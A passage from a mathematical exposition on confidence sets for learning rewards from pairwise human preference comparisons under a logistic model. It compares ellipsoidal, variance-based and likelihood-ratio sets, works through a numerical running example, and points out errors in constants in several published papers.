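Requiring this to stay below 1/δ and solving for ‖Z‖ gives the inequality. To cover all rounds, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply the argument at the first round in which the bound fails, if there is one. (Their corollary for all rounds misprints the sign of one exponent, but the theorem before it is correct.)

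The determinants measure how much the comparisons have tested. A new comparison multiplies det V by 1 + ‖x‖²_{V⁻¹}, which is large for a new direction and close to 1 for a familiar one. If every difference vector has norm at most 1, then after n comparisons

log(det V / det V₀) ≤ d log(1 + n/(κλd))

So the bound on ‖Z‖_{V⁻¹} grows only as √(d log n). An earlier bound by Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis had an extra factor of √(log n). The remaining logarithm can't be removed in the worst case.

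### From g back to θ

The mean value theorem connects differences in g to differences in θ. For any two numbers a and b, σ(a) − σ(b) = α(a − b), where α is the average slope of σ between them. Applying this to every comparison gives

g(θ₁) − g(θ₂) = G(θ₁ − θ₂), with G = Σₜ αₜxₜxₜᵀ + λI

If θ₁ and θ₂ both have norm at most S, every αₜ is at least 1/κ. This makes G at least as large as V/κ in every direction, and it explains why V contains κλI rather than λI. Using the inequality twice, at a cost of √κ each time, we get

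‖θ₁ − θ₂‖_V ≤ √κ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖_G = √κ ‖g(θ₁) − g(θ₂)‖_{G⁻¹} ≤ κ ‖g(θ₁) − g(θ₂)‖_{V⁻¹}

Let β be a bound on ‖g(θ̂) − g(θ*)‖_{V⁻¹} that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If θ̂ has norm at most S, then ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ κβ.

If θ̂ lies outside the ball, the argument uses the estimate projected back into it, θ_proj, with distances between g-values measured in the V⁻¹ norm. By the triangle inequality,

‖g(θ_proj) − g(θ*)‖ ≤ ‖g(θ_proj) − g(θ̂)‖ + ‖g(θ̂) − g(θ*)‖

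The first term on the right is no larger than the second, because θ* is itself in the ball. The sum is therefore at most 2β, which gives

‖θ* − θ_proj‖_V ≤ 2κβ

This factor of 2 comes from the triangle inequality, which the proof uses because the set of values g takes on the ball need not be convex. If the set were convex, projecting onto it would never move a point further from any member of the set, and the factor would be unnecessary. The factor also disappears when θ̂ is already in the ball.

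The set of all θ with ‖θ − θ_proj‖_V ≤ 2κβ is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the comparisons have tested often. Ellipsoids are convenient because they give a formula for the uncertainty about any new pair of segments. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated reward gap for a pair with difference vector x is off by at most 2κβ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}.

The factor κ comes entirely from the nonlinearity of σ. If people could report the reward gap itself, plus some noise, the estimate would be ordinary regularised least squares. For that problem, *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives an ellipsoid of radius R√(2 log(√(det V/det V₀)/δ)) + S√λ, where V₀ = λI, with no factor of κ.

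### How large κ gets

If m is the largest possible reward gap, then

κ = 1/σ′(m) = e^m + 2 + e^(−m)

At a gap of 2, people prefer the better segment 88% of the time and κ is about 9.5. At a gap of 4 (98.2%), κ is about 57, and at a gap of 8 (99.97%), it is about 2,983. Faury and colleagues mention advertising, where a user clicks about once in a thousand views, so κ is about 1,000. A single pair of segments has the same effect if people prefer the worse one only once in a thousand times, and long segments make such pairs more likely.

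The ellipsoid's width is roughly proportional to κ/√n, so the number of comparisons needed for a given width grows with κ². Raising the largest gap from 2 to 4 multiplies that number by about 35, and raising it from 2 to 8 multiplies it by nearly 100,000.

In the running example, people made 40 comparisons with x = (1, 0) and 10 with x = (0, 1), and the estimate with λ = 1 was (0.973, 0.287). Take S = 2 and δ = 0.05. Faury and colleagues state the classical radius as

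β = √λ S + √( log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + n/(κλd)) )

which is 4.85 here. The estimate lies inside the ball, so κβ = 46 is enough. The ellipsoid allows the first weight to vary by ±6.6 and the second by ±10.5. Since the assumption S = 2 already confined both weights to ±2, the ellipsoid contains the whole ball, and 50 comparisons have ruled out nothing.

Loose constants cause part of this. With R = 1/2, the expression under the square root can be reduced to ½ log(1/δ) + (d/4) log(1 + n/(κλd)). The penalty term can be reduced to S√(λ/κ), because V is at least κλI. With these changes and the exact determinants, β falls to 2.1 and the range for the first weight narrows to ±2.8. The region now excludes a small part of the ball near (−2, 0), but it is hardly more useful.

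### The constants for pairs of trajectories

Pacchiano and colleagues apply this 2κβ ellipsoid to comparisons of whole trajectories and base their policy-selection algorithm on it. They attribute the coverage guarantee to Lemma 1 of Faury and colleagues, but the matching result is Lemma 12 in that paper's appendix.

Their definition of κ covers too small a set of vectors. They assume that each trajectory's feature vector has norm at most B, and they define κ as the largest value of 1/σ′(⟨x, w⟩) over vectors x of norm at most B. But the vectors in the likelihood are differences of two feature vectors, which can have norm 2B if the two point in opposite directions. (With nonnegative features, the norm is at most √2·B.) The slope of σ at such a comparison can be smaller than 1/κ, so the inequality G ≥ V/κ, which the proof uses, no longer follows.

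κ grows exponentially with the gap, so doubling the gap makes κ much larger. By the formula above, if a gap of m gives κ, a gap of 2m gives (κ − 2)². When the product of B and the parameter bound is 2, the paper's definition gives 9.5, but the correct value is 57. When the product is 4, the definition gives 57 instead of 2,983. An ellipsoid with the smaller κ may still cover θ* in practice, since the derivation is loose elsewhere, but the proof doesn't establish this. Replacing B with 2B in the definition repairs the proof. The bound still depends on the number of rounds in the same way, but its constant becomes much larger.

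The radius contains a similar error. Pacchiano and colleagues write log(1 + tB/(κλd)), where t counts the rounds, but difference vectors of norm 2B would give 4B²t in place of tB. The error is mostly harmless because it is inside a logarithm and the published radius is otherwise larger than necessary. For B up to 2, the excess from using 2d where d/4 would suffice always covers it.

### Giving each answer its own variance

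The variance of εₜ is p(1 − p), where p is the true preference probability, and this equals the slope σ′(⟨xₜ, θ*⟩). It is 0.25 when the two segments have equal reward and 0.018 when their rewards differ by 4, because the person then almost always gives the same answer. The classical argument instead treats every answer as equally noisy.

The Hessian at θ* therefore equals the accumulated variance of the noise sum plus λI:

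H(θ*) = Σₜ Var(εₜ) xₜxₜᵀ + λI

This makes H(θ*) the natural matrix for scaling Z. The sub-Gaussian inequality can bound ‖Z‖ in this norm, but only by way of H ≥ V/κ, which costs a factor of √κ. Faury and colleagues prove a direct bound instead. Provided that ‖xₜ‖ ≤ 1 and |εₜ| ≤ 1, with probability at least 1 − δ in all rounds,

‖Z‖_{H(θ*)⁻¹} ≤ √λ/2 + (2/√λ) · [ log( √(det H(θ*) / λ^d) / δ ) + d log 2 ]

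They call it Bernstein-like, after the classical inequality that uses the variance of a bounded variable as well as its range. Later papers on inequalities for such sums include *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales* (2024) and *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025).

Adding √λ S for the penalty and bounding the determinant gives a radius that the learner can compute:

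γ = √λ(S + ½) + (2/√λ) log( 2^d (1 + n/(4dλ))^(d/2) / δ )

The confidence set consists of all θ with norm at most S that satisfy

‖g(θ) − g(θ̂)‖_{H(θ)⁻¹} ≤ γ

The learner doesn't know θ* and so cannot compute H(θ*), so it evaluates the Hessian at the candidate θ instead. When θ = θ*, the condition is the event that the inequality guarantees, so coverage follows. The proof uses neither the mean value theorem nor a projection, and it holds even if θ̂ lies outside the ball.

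### Why λ has to grow

The new inequality has a 1/√λ in front of the logarithm, where the sub-Gaussian one has a square root over it. The difference comes from a restriction in the proof. The gambler's fortune is now exp(⟨u, Z⟩ − Σₜ Var(εₜ)⟨u, xₜ⟩²), and the expected factor is at most 1 if

E[exp(vε)] ≤ exp(v² Var(ε)), where v = ⟨u, x⟩

This inequality holds for |v| ≤ 1 but can fail badly for larger v. For example, if an answer has probability 0.001, then ε is 0.999 when that answer occurs and −0.001 otherwise. At v = 10, the left side is about 23 and the right side is about 1.1. Faury and colleagues therefore restrict u to vectors of length at most 1 and average over a normal distribution cut off at that length.

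In the sub-Gaussian proof, the vector u that contributes most to the average gets longer as Z grows, which gives a bound on ‖Z‖². Here u can have length at most ½, so the proof uses a vector that points along H⁻¹Z, scaled by √λ so that the length limit always holds. The exponent is then (√λ/2)‖Z‖ − λ/4, which is linear in ‖Z‖. If A is the bracketed term in the inequality, requiring this exponent to be at most A gives ‖Z‖ ≤ √λ/2 + 2A/√λ.

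Over T rounds, A is of order d log T. With λ fixed at 1, the bound is also of order d log T, which is worse than the √(d log T) of the sub-Gaussian inequality. With λ = d log T, both terms are of order √(d log T). A larger λ makes the bound worse again because of the √λ terms. If we enlarge the running example to 5,700 comparisons in the same proportions, with S = 2, the radius γ is 24.4 for λ = 1, 14.3 for λ = d log T = 17.3, and 79 for λ = 1,000.

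The learner has to know T in advance to set λ this way, and the larger penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. The set accounts for that bias through the term √λ S.

### Self-concordance

A condition on g determines whether θ is in the set. To bound the distance from θ to θ*, or the error in a prediction, we still have to compare the average slopes in G with the slopes in H. The classical proof replaces every slope with the worst one, 1/κ. Faury and colleagues instead use the fact that the slope of σ can't change quickly.

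Differentiating σ′ = σ(1 − σ) gives σ″ = σ′(1 − 2σ). Since 1 − 2σ lies between −1 and 1,

|σ″| ≤ σ′

This is self-concordance. It means that the logarithm of the slope changes by at most 1 when the reward gap changes by 1, so moving from gap z₁ to gap z₂ shrinks the slope by a factor of at most e^|z₁ − z₂|. Averaging the slope over the whole interval gives a better bound:

average slope between z₁ and z₂ ≥ σ′(z₁) / (1 + |z₁ − z₂|)

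When ‖x‖ ≤ 1, two parameters in the ball give reward gaps that differ by at most 2S, so G ≥ H(θ)/(1 + 2S) in every direction, where θ is either parameter. The factor 1 + 2S replaces κ in the comparison of slopes. It is 9 instead of 57 for S = 4, and 17 instead of 2,983 for S = 8. If trajectory features have norm up to B, we first divide the difference vectors by 2B and multiply the parameter bound by 2B, so S here means the largest reward gap.

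Self-concordance works so well here because it bounds σ″ relative to σ′. *Almost Free* (Liu, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) notes that bounding |σ″| from above and σ′ from below separately, over gaps between −s and s, only bounds the ratio |σ″|/σ′ by a quantity of order e^s, although the ratio never exceeds 1. The paper credits Faury and colleagues with first using the property for logistic bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a yes or a no. It also proves that the property holds, with a factor in place of the 1, for a broad class of distributions that includes the Poisson and the exponential.

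Repeating the chain of inequalities from the classical proof with H in place of V gives, when θ̂ is in the ball,

‖θ* − θ̂‖_{H(θ*)} ≤ (1 + 2S)γ

With a projection, the factor is 2 + 4S. Lopsided comparisons still carry little information, so H gives them little weight. The region is therefore wide in the directions of those comparisons and narrow elsewhere. The classical ellipsoid's radius contains the factor κ, which widens it in every direction.

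### A region that is no longer an ellipsoid

The matrix H(θ) changes with the candidate θ, whereas in an ellipsoid the distance from the centre to every candidate is measured with the same matrix. The simpler region ‖θ − θ̂‖_{H(θ)} ≤ (1 + 2S)γ shows the effect in the running example with 50 comparisons. Moving the first weight up one unit from 0.973 counts as a distance of 2.3, and moving it down one unit counts as 3.3, because σ is flatter at higher values. The region therefore extends further up than down, towards values that are hard to distinguish using the answers.

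In the exact set, the left side involves g, which also flattens, and the two effects nearly cancel close to the estimate. With 5,700 comparisons and S = 2, the first weight can lie between 0.60 and 1.55, almost symmetrically around an estimate of 1.08. Further away the effects no longer cancel, and in several dimensions the boundary has no simple formula. Finding the parameter in the set that makes a given policy look best is therefore computationally harder than with an ellipsoid.

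For 5,700 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the table gives half the width of each region's range for the first weight, ignoring the limit S. Both ellipsoids use λ = 1. The estimate is in the ball, so no factor of 2 applies. The sharper constants come from the section on κ.

| S | κ | Ellipsoid, published radius | Ellipsoid, sharper constants | Variance-based set, λ = 17.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
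| 4 | 57 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2,983 | 357 | 51 | 1.2 |

Each row uses the same data and differs only in the assumed limit S. The observed share of 75% in the first kind of comparison suggests a gap of about 1.1. The ellipsoid becomes useless as S grows because it allows for slopes far from those at any of these comparisons. The variance-based set widens much more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 as S goes from 2 to 8. At S = 2, the ellipsoid with careful constants is smaller than the variance-based set, so the older method isn't obsolete for small reward gaps. All three sets are much wider than the conventional fixed-sample interval of about ±0.07, which relies on a normal approximation and has no guarantee if the data are checked repeatedly.

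One can also keep the ellipsoid and use the Hessian at the estimate. Liu and Harchaoui (2023) prove coverage for such a region in *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance*. They contrast self-concordance, which limits how fast the Hessian can vary, with strong convexity, which only puts a crude lower bound on it. Their result requires independent data and a fixed sample size, so it doesn't cover a learner that picks its own comparisons. It also requires n to exceed a threshold that grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at θ* shrinks. If most comparisons are lopsided, that eigenvalue can be exponentially small in the reward gap, so the problem κ caused for the region's width now affects the minimum sample size.

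### Why κ leaves the leading term of the regret

Faury and colleagues built their set for logistic bandits and measured regret in probability. In each round, the regret is the difference between the best option's chance of a yes and the chosen option's chance. Their algorithms add to each option's predicted probability a bonus at least as large as the possible prediction error, and pick the option with the highest total. The regret over all rounds is then at most twice the sum of the chosen options' bonuses, so smaller bounds on the error give a smaller bound on the regret.

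Suppose the learner has tried one option n times, and σ has slope s at that option's value, ⟨x, θ*⟩. The uncertainty about ⟨x, θ*⟩ is roughly 1/√(ns), which is large when s is small. But an error in ⟨x, θ*⟩ changes the predicted probability only s times as much, so the uncertainty about the probability is about √(s/n). With n = 1,000 and ⟨x, θ*⟩ = 4, the uncertainty is 0.24 for the value and 0.004 for the probability. With ⟨x, θ*⟩ = 0, it is 0.06 for the value and 0.016 for the probability. Errors in the value therefore affect the prediction less when the value is harder to estimate. Older analyses used the smallest slope to bound the uncertainty about the value and the largest slope, 1/4, to bound its effect on the probability, although the two slopes can't occur at the same point.

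In the precise version, the slope between θ and θ* is at most σ′(⟨x, θ⟩) plus a quarter of the error in ⟨x, θ⟩, since |σ″| never exceeds 1/4. Multiplying by the error itself gives one term that is linear in it and one that is quadratic. For every θ in the set, the prediction error is at most

(2 + 4S) γ σ′(⟨x, θ⟩) ‖x‖_{H(θ)⁻¹} + (1 + 2S) κγ² ‖x‖²_{V⁻¹}

The constant κ appears only in the quadratic term. The determinant argument from the noise bound shows that the squared norms ‖x‖²_{V⁻¹} add up to something of order d log T over T rounds. The linear term contains norms that are not squared, and these add up to order √(dT log T). After multiplying by γ and γ², with λ = d log T, the regret is of order

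d√T log T + κd² (log T)²

An earlier algorithm by Filippi and colleagues had a bound of order κd√T (log T)^(3/2). Faury and colleagues also get an intermediate result of order √κ · d√T log T by using the new inequality with cruder bounds on the slope.

The sum of the linear terms still poses a difficulty because the matrix H(θ) depends on the current estimate. A new estimate could assign smaller slopes to old rounds and undo the accumulated information. To prevent this, the algorithm restricts later estimates so that, for each past option x, |⟨x, θ⟩| does not exceed the largest value the confidence set allowed when the learner chose x. The slope for each old round therefore never falls below a fixed minimum.

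Ignoring constants, with d = 10, the second-order term exceeds the leading term until T reaches about 1.9 million for κ = 9.5, about 110 million for κ = 57 and about 660 billion for κ = 2,983. Christiano and colleagues used between 700 and 5,500 human answers per task in their experiments. With so few answers, a regret bound without κ in its leading term is a poor guide to the actual regret, though the confidence set behind the bound can still be far smaller than the ellipsoid, as the table shows.

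The cancellation also depends on measuring regret in probability. Pacchiano and colleagues measure it in total reward, and show that the two measures agree up to constant factors when the feature and parameter bounds are both at most 1. The measures can differ widely for larger reward gaps, since σ has nearly the same value at a gap of 6 as at 8. An error in reward is not multiplied by the small slope of σ, so the same argument gives a bound that still contains a factor of √κ.

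## Sets built from the likelihood ratio

The sets in the last section come from converting a bound on the gradient into a bound on θ. That conversion introduces either κ, or a large λ and a factor of 1 + 2S. A more direct approach is to compare how well a candidate θ explains the answers with how well the best available candidate does.

Write ℓ(θ) for the negative log-likelihood of the answers, without a penalty. In this section θ̂ is the constrained estimate, which minimises ℓ over all θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ S. The confidence set is

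C = { θ : ‖θ‖ ≤ S and ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ̂) ≤ β² }

The set contains every candidate under which the observed answers are at most e^(β²) times less probable than under θ̂. Since ℓ is convex, the set is convex for any data. The idea of building confidence sequences from likelihood ratios dates to Darling and Robbins in 1967. For logistic models, it remained difficult to find a β² that is provably large enough but still small enough to be useful.

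### A fair bet against the truth

The proof by Lee and colleagues begins with one fixed candidate θ and the ratio

M(θ) = exp(ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ))

This is the probability that θ assigns to the answers so far, divided by the probability that θ* assigns to them. It starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by a new factor. Suppose the true probability that a person prefers the first segment is 67%, and the candidate puts it at 80%. If the person does prefer the first segment, M grows by a factor of about 1.2, and otherwise it shrinks by a factor of about 0.6. In general, if p is the true probability and q the candidate's, the expected factor is

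p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1

So M(θ) behaves like the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets. The likelihood ratio doesn't require the extra conditions that kept the expected factor at or below 1 in the gradient proofs, because the true probabilities cancel exactly, however lopsided the comparison and however far θ is from θ*. The choice of which pair to show may again depend on all earlier answers.

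### From one candidate to a radius

Nobody knows in advance which candidate to bet on, so the proof averages M(θ) over the uniform distribution on the ball ‖θ‖ ≤ S. An average of fair fortunes is itself a fair fortune. By Ville's inequality, which is the rule about gamblers from the last section, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, in all rounds at once,

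ℓ(θ*) < log(1/δ) − log A, where A is the average of exp(−ℓ(θ)) over the ball

The right-hand side is computable from the data, so this is already a confidence sequence. But A is an integral over d dimensions, so Lee and colleagues introduce the estimate θ̂ to avoid computing it.

Shrinking the ball by a factor c between 0 and 1 and moving it towards θ̂ gives the region of all points (1 − c)θ̂ + cθ with ‖θ‖ ≤ S. This region has three useful properties.

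- It lies inside the original ball, because θ̂ does and the ball is convex.
- It takes up a share c^d of the volume.
- None of its points is farther than 2Sc from θ̂.

If ℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance, then ℓ is at most ℓ(θ̂) + 2SLc throughout the region. Ignoring the rest of the ball can only lower the average, so

A ≥ c^d · exp(−ℓ(θ̂) − 2SLc)

Substituting this into the inequality above gives

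ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ̂) ≤ log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2SLc

A small c is expensive because the region then has little volume, while a large c is expensive because the region contains points that explain the answers badly. The best choice is c = d/(2SL), or c = 1 if that is smaller, and the result is the published radius:

β² = log(1/δ) + d log(max{e, 2eSL/d})

Lee and colleagues present the argument as a PAC-Bayes bound. Such bounds limit the average loss under a "posterior" distribution in terms of its divergence from a "prior". When both distributions are uniform, the divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of their supports' volumes, d log(1/c), and the general theorem reduces to the steps above. They describe the choice of uniform distributions as their main technical novelty in this part.

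The proof requires an estimate inside the ball, and the regularised estimate may lie outside it. The estimate doesn't have to be the exact minimiser θ̂. If a solver returns some other θ′ with norm at most S, then ℓ(θ′) is at least ℓ(θ̂), so replacing θ̂ with θ′ in the definition of C only enlarges the set. In the running example with S = 2, using the regularised estimate (0.973, 0.287) would raise the effective β² by just 0.08.

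### How steep the likelihood can be

For comparisons with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, Lee and colleagues take L = (1 + S/2)n. The gradient of ℓ at θ is a sum of n difference vectors, each multiplied by σ(⟨xₜ, θ⟩) − yₜ. They bound this multiplier by comparing both terms with the true probability σ(⟨xₜ, θ*⟩), which differs from yₜ by at most 1 and from σ(⟨xₜ, θ⟩) by at most S/2.

That extra step makes sense in their setting, which covers many response distributions besides the binary one. Binary answers don't need it, because a probability and an answer in {0, 1} differ by at most 1. So L = n is enough, which lowers β² by d log(1 + S/2) once there are more than a handful of answers.

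With L = n, the parameter bound S affects the radius only through the volume of the ball. Doubling S multiplies that volume by 2^d and so adds d log 2 to the radius. The radius has no factor of κ, and S appears only inside the logarithm.

The dependence on d is a bigger problem. With 100 features, S = 2 and 700 comparisons (the number of answers per task in the simulated robotics experiments of Christiano and colleagues), the published radius is about 505. If ‖x‖ ≤ 1, no allowed parameter gives any answer a probability above 88%, so the log-likelihood of the best conceivable θ̂ exceeds that of θ = 0 by at most 0.566 per comparison, or 396 in total. This is less than the radius, so the set contains θ = 0 whatever people answer. No pattern of answers could exclude θ = 0 before about 950 comparisons.

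### Fifty comparisons

In the running example, with its 50 comparisons and S = 2, the constrained estimate is (1.099, 0.405), and ℓ(θ̂) = 29.22. Set δ = 0.05. Then L = 100 and

β² = log 20 + 2 log(200e) = 3.0 + 12.6 = 15.6

At θ = 0, every answer has probability ½ and ℓ(0) = 50 log 2 = 34.66. This is only 5.4 more than ℓ at the estimate, so θ = 0 is well inside the set, and this method can't exclude the possibility that people have no preference. If people kept answering in the same proportions, this difference would grow by 0.109 per comparison, while β² would grow only as 2 log n. The difference would exceed β² at about 166 comparisons, and the set would then exclude θ = 0.

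The likelihood-ratio set excludes nearly 30% of the ball of radius 2, whereas the classical ellipsoid with its published radius contained the entire ball. The first weight can't fall below −0.76, and the second, which is informed by only 10 comparisons, can still take any value from −2 to 2.

A conventional analysis would give a much smaller region. The usual large-sample threshold for a likelihood-ratio region is half the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For d = 2 this equals log(1/δ), or 3.0, so the conventional region easily excludes θ = 0. Its coverage is approximate and holds only for a single look at the data, but the time-uniform guarantee comes with a much higher threshold, 15.6 instead of 3.0.

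### What the small region costs

Most of that jump comes from the last step of the proof. In the example, c = d/(2SL) = 0.005, so the small region is a disc of radius 0.01. It contains 0.0025% of the ball's volume, which adds a term of 2 log 200 = 10.6. Many parameters outside the disc fit the answers nearly as well, but the proof leaves them out.

The region has to be so small because the proof assumes that ℓ rises at the steepest possible rate L in every direction from θ̂. If θ̂ lies strictly inside the ball, however, the gradient there is zero, and ℓ rises quadratically. The slope of σ is at most ¼, so ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ̂) is at most (n/8)‖θ − θ̂‖². Using this bound in the same proof gives, when nS² ≥ d,

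β² = log(1/δ) + (d/2) log(nS²/d) + d/2

The best c is now √(d/(nS²)), or 0.1 in the example, and β² falls to 8.6. The coefficient of the term in log n is halved. At the same proportions, excluding θ = 0 would take about 84 comparisons instead of 166. On separated data, or whenever θ̂ is on the boundary, the gradient may not be zero, so this shortcut does not apply.

With two features, one can also compute A numerically instead of using the small region. The inequality then gives β² = 5.2, and θ = 0 is outside the set because its value is 5.4. So 50 comparisons are enough to reject "no preference at all", with the full guarantee in all rounds. The published radius fails to exclude θ = 0 only because its bound on the integral is so loose.

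The exact version has a Bayesian interpretation. Under a uniform prior, exp(−ℓ(θ))/A is the ratio of posterior to prior density, so the set contains every θ whose posterior density is at least δ times its prior density. At θ = 0 the posterior density is about 4% of the prior density, just under the 5% limit, so the set excludes θ = 0.

The integral is easy to compute with two features but hard with hundreds. Sampling methods can estimate it, but an overestimate of A would make the set too small, so the guarantee would also depend on the sampling error. Other methods avoid the integral by scoring each answer with an estimate fitted only to the previous answers. The resulting ratio is again a fair bet, and the radius is log(1/δ). However, the early estimates are fitted to few answers and predict badly, so ℓ(θ) compares well with them for more values of θ, which makes the set larger.

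### The earlier radius

The same three researchers had published a set of the same form shortly before. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion*, prove coverage for

β² = 10d log(Sn/(4d) + e) + 2(S + e − 2) log(1/δ)

up to a difference of one in how they count rounds. This already improved on a set by Abeille and colleagues from 2021, whose β² was of order dS³ log n, or dS log n with a better choice of penalty.

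The earlier proof uses a hypothetical online learner that predicts each answer before seeing it. The excess loss of θ* over θ̂ then equals the learner's excess loss over θ̂, plus a sum of random errors, minus a sum of divergences between the true and predicted probabilities. For the first term, the proof uses a bound by Foster and colleagues that grows only logarithmically in S. Their algorithm is very slow, but nobody has to run it because the proof relies only on its existence.

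The factor of S comes from the random errors. Each error is a noise term multiplied by the difference between two reward gaps, and that difference can be as large as 2S. The negative divergences offset the variance of the sum of these errors, but self-concordance guarantees only 1/(2 + 2S) of the ideal offset. Making the offset sufficient introduces a term of about 2S log(1/δ). The newer proof does not need this offset because it never isolates a sum of random errors.

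In the running example, the older β² is about 71. Every parameter in the ball has a log-likelihood within 43 of the maximum, so the set excludes none of them. The term with the factor S contributes only 16 of the 71, and the rest comes from the constant 10 in the borrowed bound. For moderate S, the newer radius is therefore smaller mainly because of its constants, although the paper introducing it emphasises the removal of S.

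The table gives the range of each weight after 50 comparisons, ignoring the limit ‖θ‖ ≤ 2.

| Radius | β² | First weight | Second weight | Contains θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, from an online learner | 71 | −3.1 to 9.4 | −13.0 to 19.4 | yes |
| Published, with L = (1 + S/2)n | 15.6 | −0.76 to 3.71 | −3.68 to 5.57 | yes |
| Quadratic bound near θ̂ | 8.6 | −0.29 to 2.89 | −2.41 to 3.78 | yes |
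| Exact average over the ball | 5.2 | 0.00 to 2.43 | −1.71 to 2.84 | no |

Lee and colleagues leave open whether their newer radius is optimal. They cite a lower bound by Duchi and Haque for time-uniform estimation in general, which shows that the error must be at least of order √(log log n / n). The sets here shrink like √(log n / n), so it may be possible to improve their dependence on n.

### Simulations

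Both papers test their sets on logistic bandits. In the newer one, Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds with d = 2 and δ = 0.05. Each round offered 20 options drawn at random from the unit disc. The true parameter had norm S − 1, with S equal to 4, 6, 8 or 10, and they repeated each setting ten times. The learner always picked the option with the highest reward under any parameter in its confidence set. They used the theorem's radius without tuning.

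The learner with the likelihood-ratio set ranked in the top three of seven methods for every S, and seemed to be the best for S = 8 and S = 10. Of the two methods that came close to it, one used the likelihood-ratio set of Emmenegger and colleagues (2023), which relies on a sequence of estimates. The other adds random perturbations to the likelihood and has no set of this kind. The two likelihood-ratio sets were also visibly tighter than the other methods' sets at the end of the run.

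In their earlier paper, Lee and colleagues likewise report lower regret and a tighter set than previous methods. In the newer experiments, the older set ended up much tighter than the ellipsoid described below, yet the learner using it had much higher regret than the one using the ellipsoid. The authors suspect that the shape of the set interacts with the available options, and they leave the question to future work. A small set after the last round is evidently not enough for low regret, which accumulates from the first round.

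These are simulated answers from the assumed model in two dimensions. They show that the constants are small enough to use, but not how the sets behave with human raters or hundreds of features.

### Relaxing the set to an ellipsoid

To find the largest reward gap that the set allows for a new pair, the learner has to maximise ⟨x, θ⟩ over C. The problem is convex, so a solver will find the answer, but the learner has to solve it again for every pair it considers. An ellipsoid gives the answer by formula. Lee and colleagues therefore also prove that, for any λ ≥ 0, θ* satisfies

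‖θ* − θ̂‖²_{H} ≤ 2(1 + S)(4S²λ + β²)

in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here H is the Hessian at θ̂, including the term λI, and β² is the published radius. If γ denotes the right-hand side, the reward gap of any pair lies within √γ · ‖x‖_{H⁻¹} of its estimate.

The derivation expands ℓ around θ̂ to second order:

ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ̂) = ⟨∇ℓ(θ̂), θ* − θ̂⟩ + Σₜ wₜ ⟨xₜ, θ* − θ̂⟩²

Because θ̂ minimises ℓ over a convex set, ℓ can't initially decrease along the line from θ̂ to any other point in the set. The gradient term is therefore at least zero, and the proof can drop it. Each weight wₜ is an average of the slope of σ between the two parameters, multiplied by ½. By self-concordance, wₜ is at least σ′(⟨xₜ, θ̂⟩)/(2 + 2S), which gives the factor 2(1 + S). Adding λI to the Hessian adds the term λ‖θ* − θ̂‖², which is at most 4S²λ.

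In the running example with λ = 0, the Hessian is diag(7.5, 2.4) and γ is 6 × 15.6 = 93.6. The ellipsoid's half-widths are √(93.6/7.5) = 3.5 and √(93.6/2.4) = 6.2. It therefore contains the entire ball of radius 2, so the relaxation rules out none of the parameters in the ball that the likelihood-ratio set excluded.

A positive λ makes both ranges wider here. λ must be positive when the comparisons leave some direction untested, because H is then not invertible at λ = 0. The half-width in such a direction always exceeds S√(8(1 + S)), which is 9.8 for S = 2. The limit ‖θ‖ ≤ S is far stricter, so it helps to keep it alongside the ellipsoid, even though the closed formula then gives only an upper bound on the uncertainty.

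For the full likelihood-ratio set, Lee and colleagues prove a regret bound whose leading term has no polynomial factor of S. Their ellipsoidal relaxation is faster to use but adds such factors.

### The version for trajectories

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues adapt the set to comparisons of discounted trajectories, and they go one step further in simplifying it. They replace the Hessian with the design matrix V = Σₜ xₜxₜᵀ + λI. Suppose the feature vector of each step has norm at most F, and future steps are discounted by γ per step (here the discount factor). A trajectory's feature sum then has norm at most F/(1 − γ), and a difference vector has norm at most D = 2F/(1 − γ). Their result, with one constant corrected, is

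‖θ* − θ̂‖²_V ≤ 2κ [ log(1/δ) + d log(max{e, 2eSDn/d}) ] + 4λS²

The bracketed expression is the likelihood-ratio radius with L = Dn. This is the direct bound for binary answers, without the factor 1 + S/2. The constant κ is defined over all vectors of norm up to D, so it covers differences between trajectories as well as single trajectories.

The printed lemma has κ where this formula has 2κ. The second-order expansion multiplies the average of the slope by ½, and the published proof omits this factor when it replaces every slope with 1/κ. The omission doesn't change the order of the bound. It is also harmless in the running example, because the exact average allows a β² of 5.2, less than half of the 14.2 in the bracket. But the published proof doesn't establish coverage for the smaller ellipsoid.

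Taking the square root shows that the width of this ellipsoid grows with √κ, rather than with κ as in the classical ellipsoid. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note the same improvement over the bound of Zhu and colleagues. The gradient argument introduces a factor of √κ twice. Here the likelihood radius contains no κ, so the factor enters only once, from replacing the curvature of ℓ with its worst case.

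Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use V instead of the Hessian partly because it is faster to update. After a new comparison, a rank-one formula updates V⁻¹ in about d² operations. The Hessian depends on θ̂, so each new estimate changes the weight of every past comparison, and the learner has to rebuild the matrix from all the data. This difference matters for a system that evaluates many candidate pairs between answers. They also argue that the Hessian wouldn't improve their final result, since √κ reappears in the regret bound anyway.

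In the running example, κ = 9.5 and V is diag(40, 10) if λ is negligible. The half-widths are 2.6 and 5.2, smaller than the 3.5 and 6.2 of the Hessian ellipsoid, even though the worst-case slope should give a cruder bound. The bound is tighter here because S is small. At S = 2 the smallest possible slope is 0.105, while self-concordance guarantees only a third of the slope at the estimate, or 0.0625 for the first kind of comparison.

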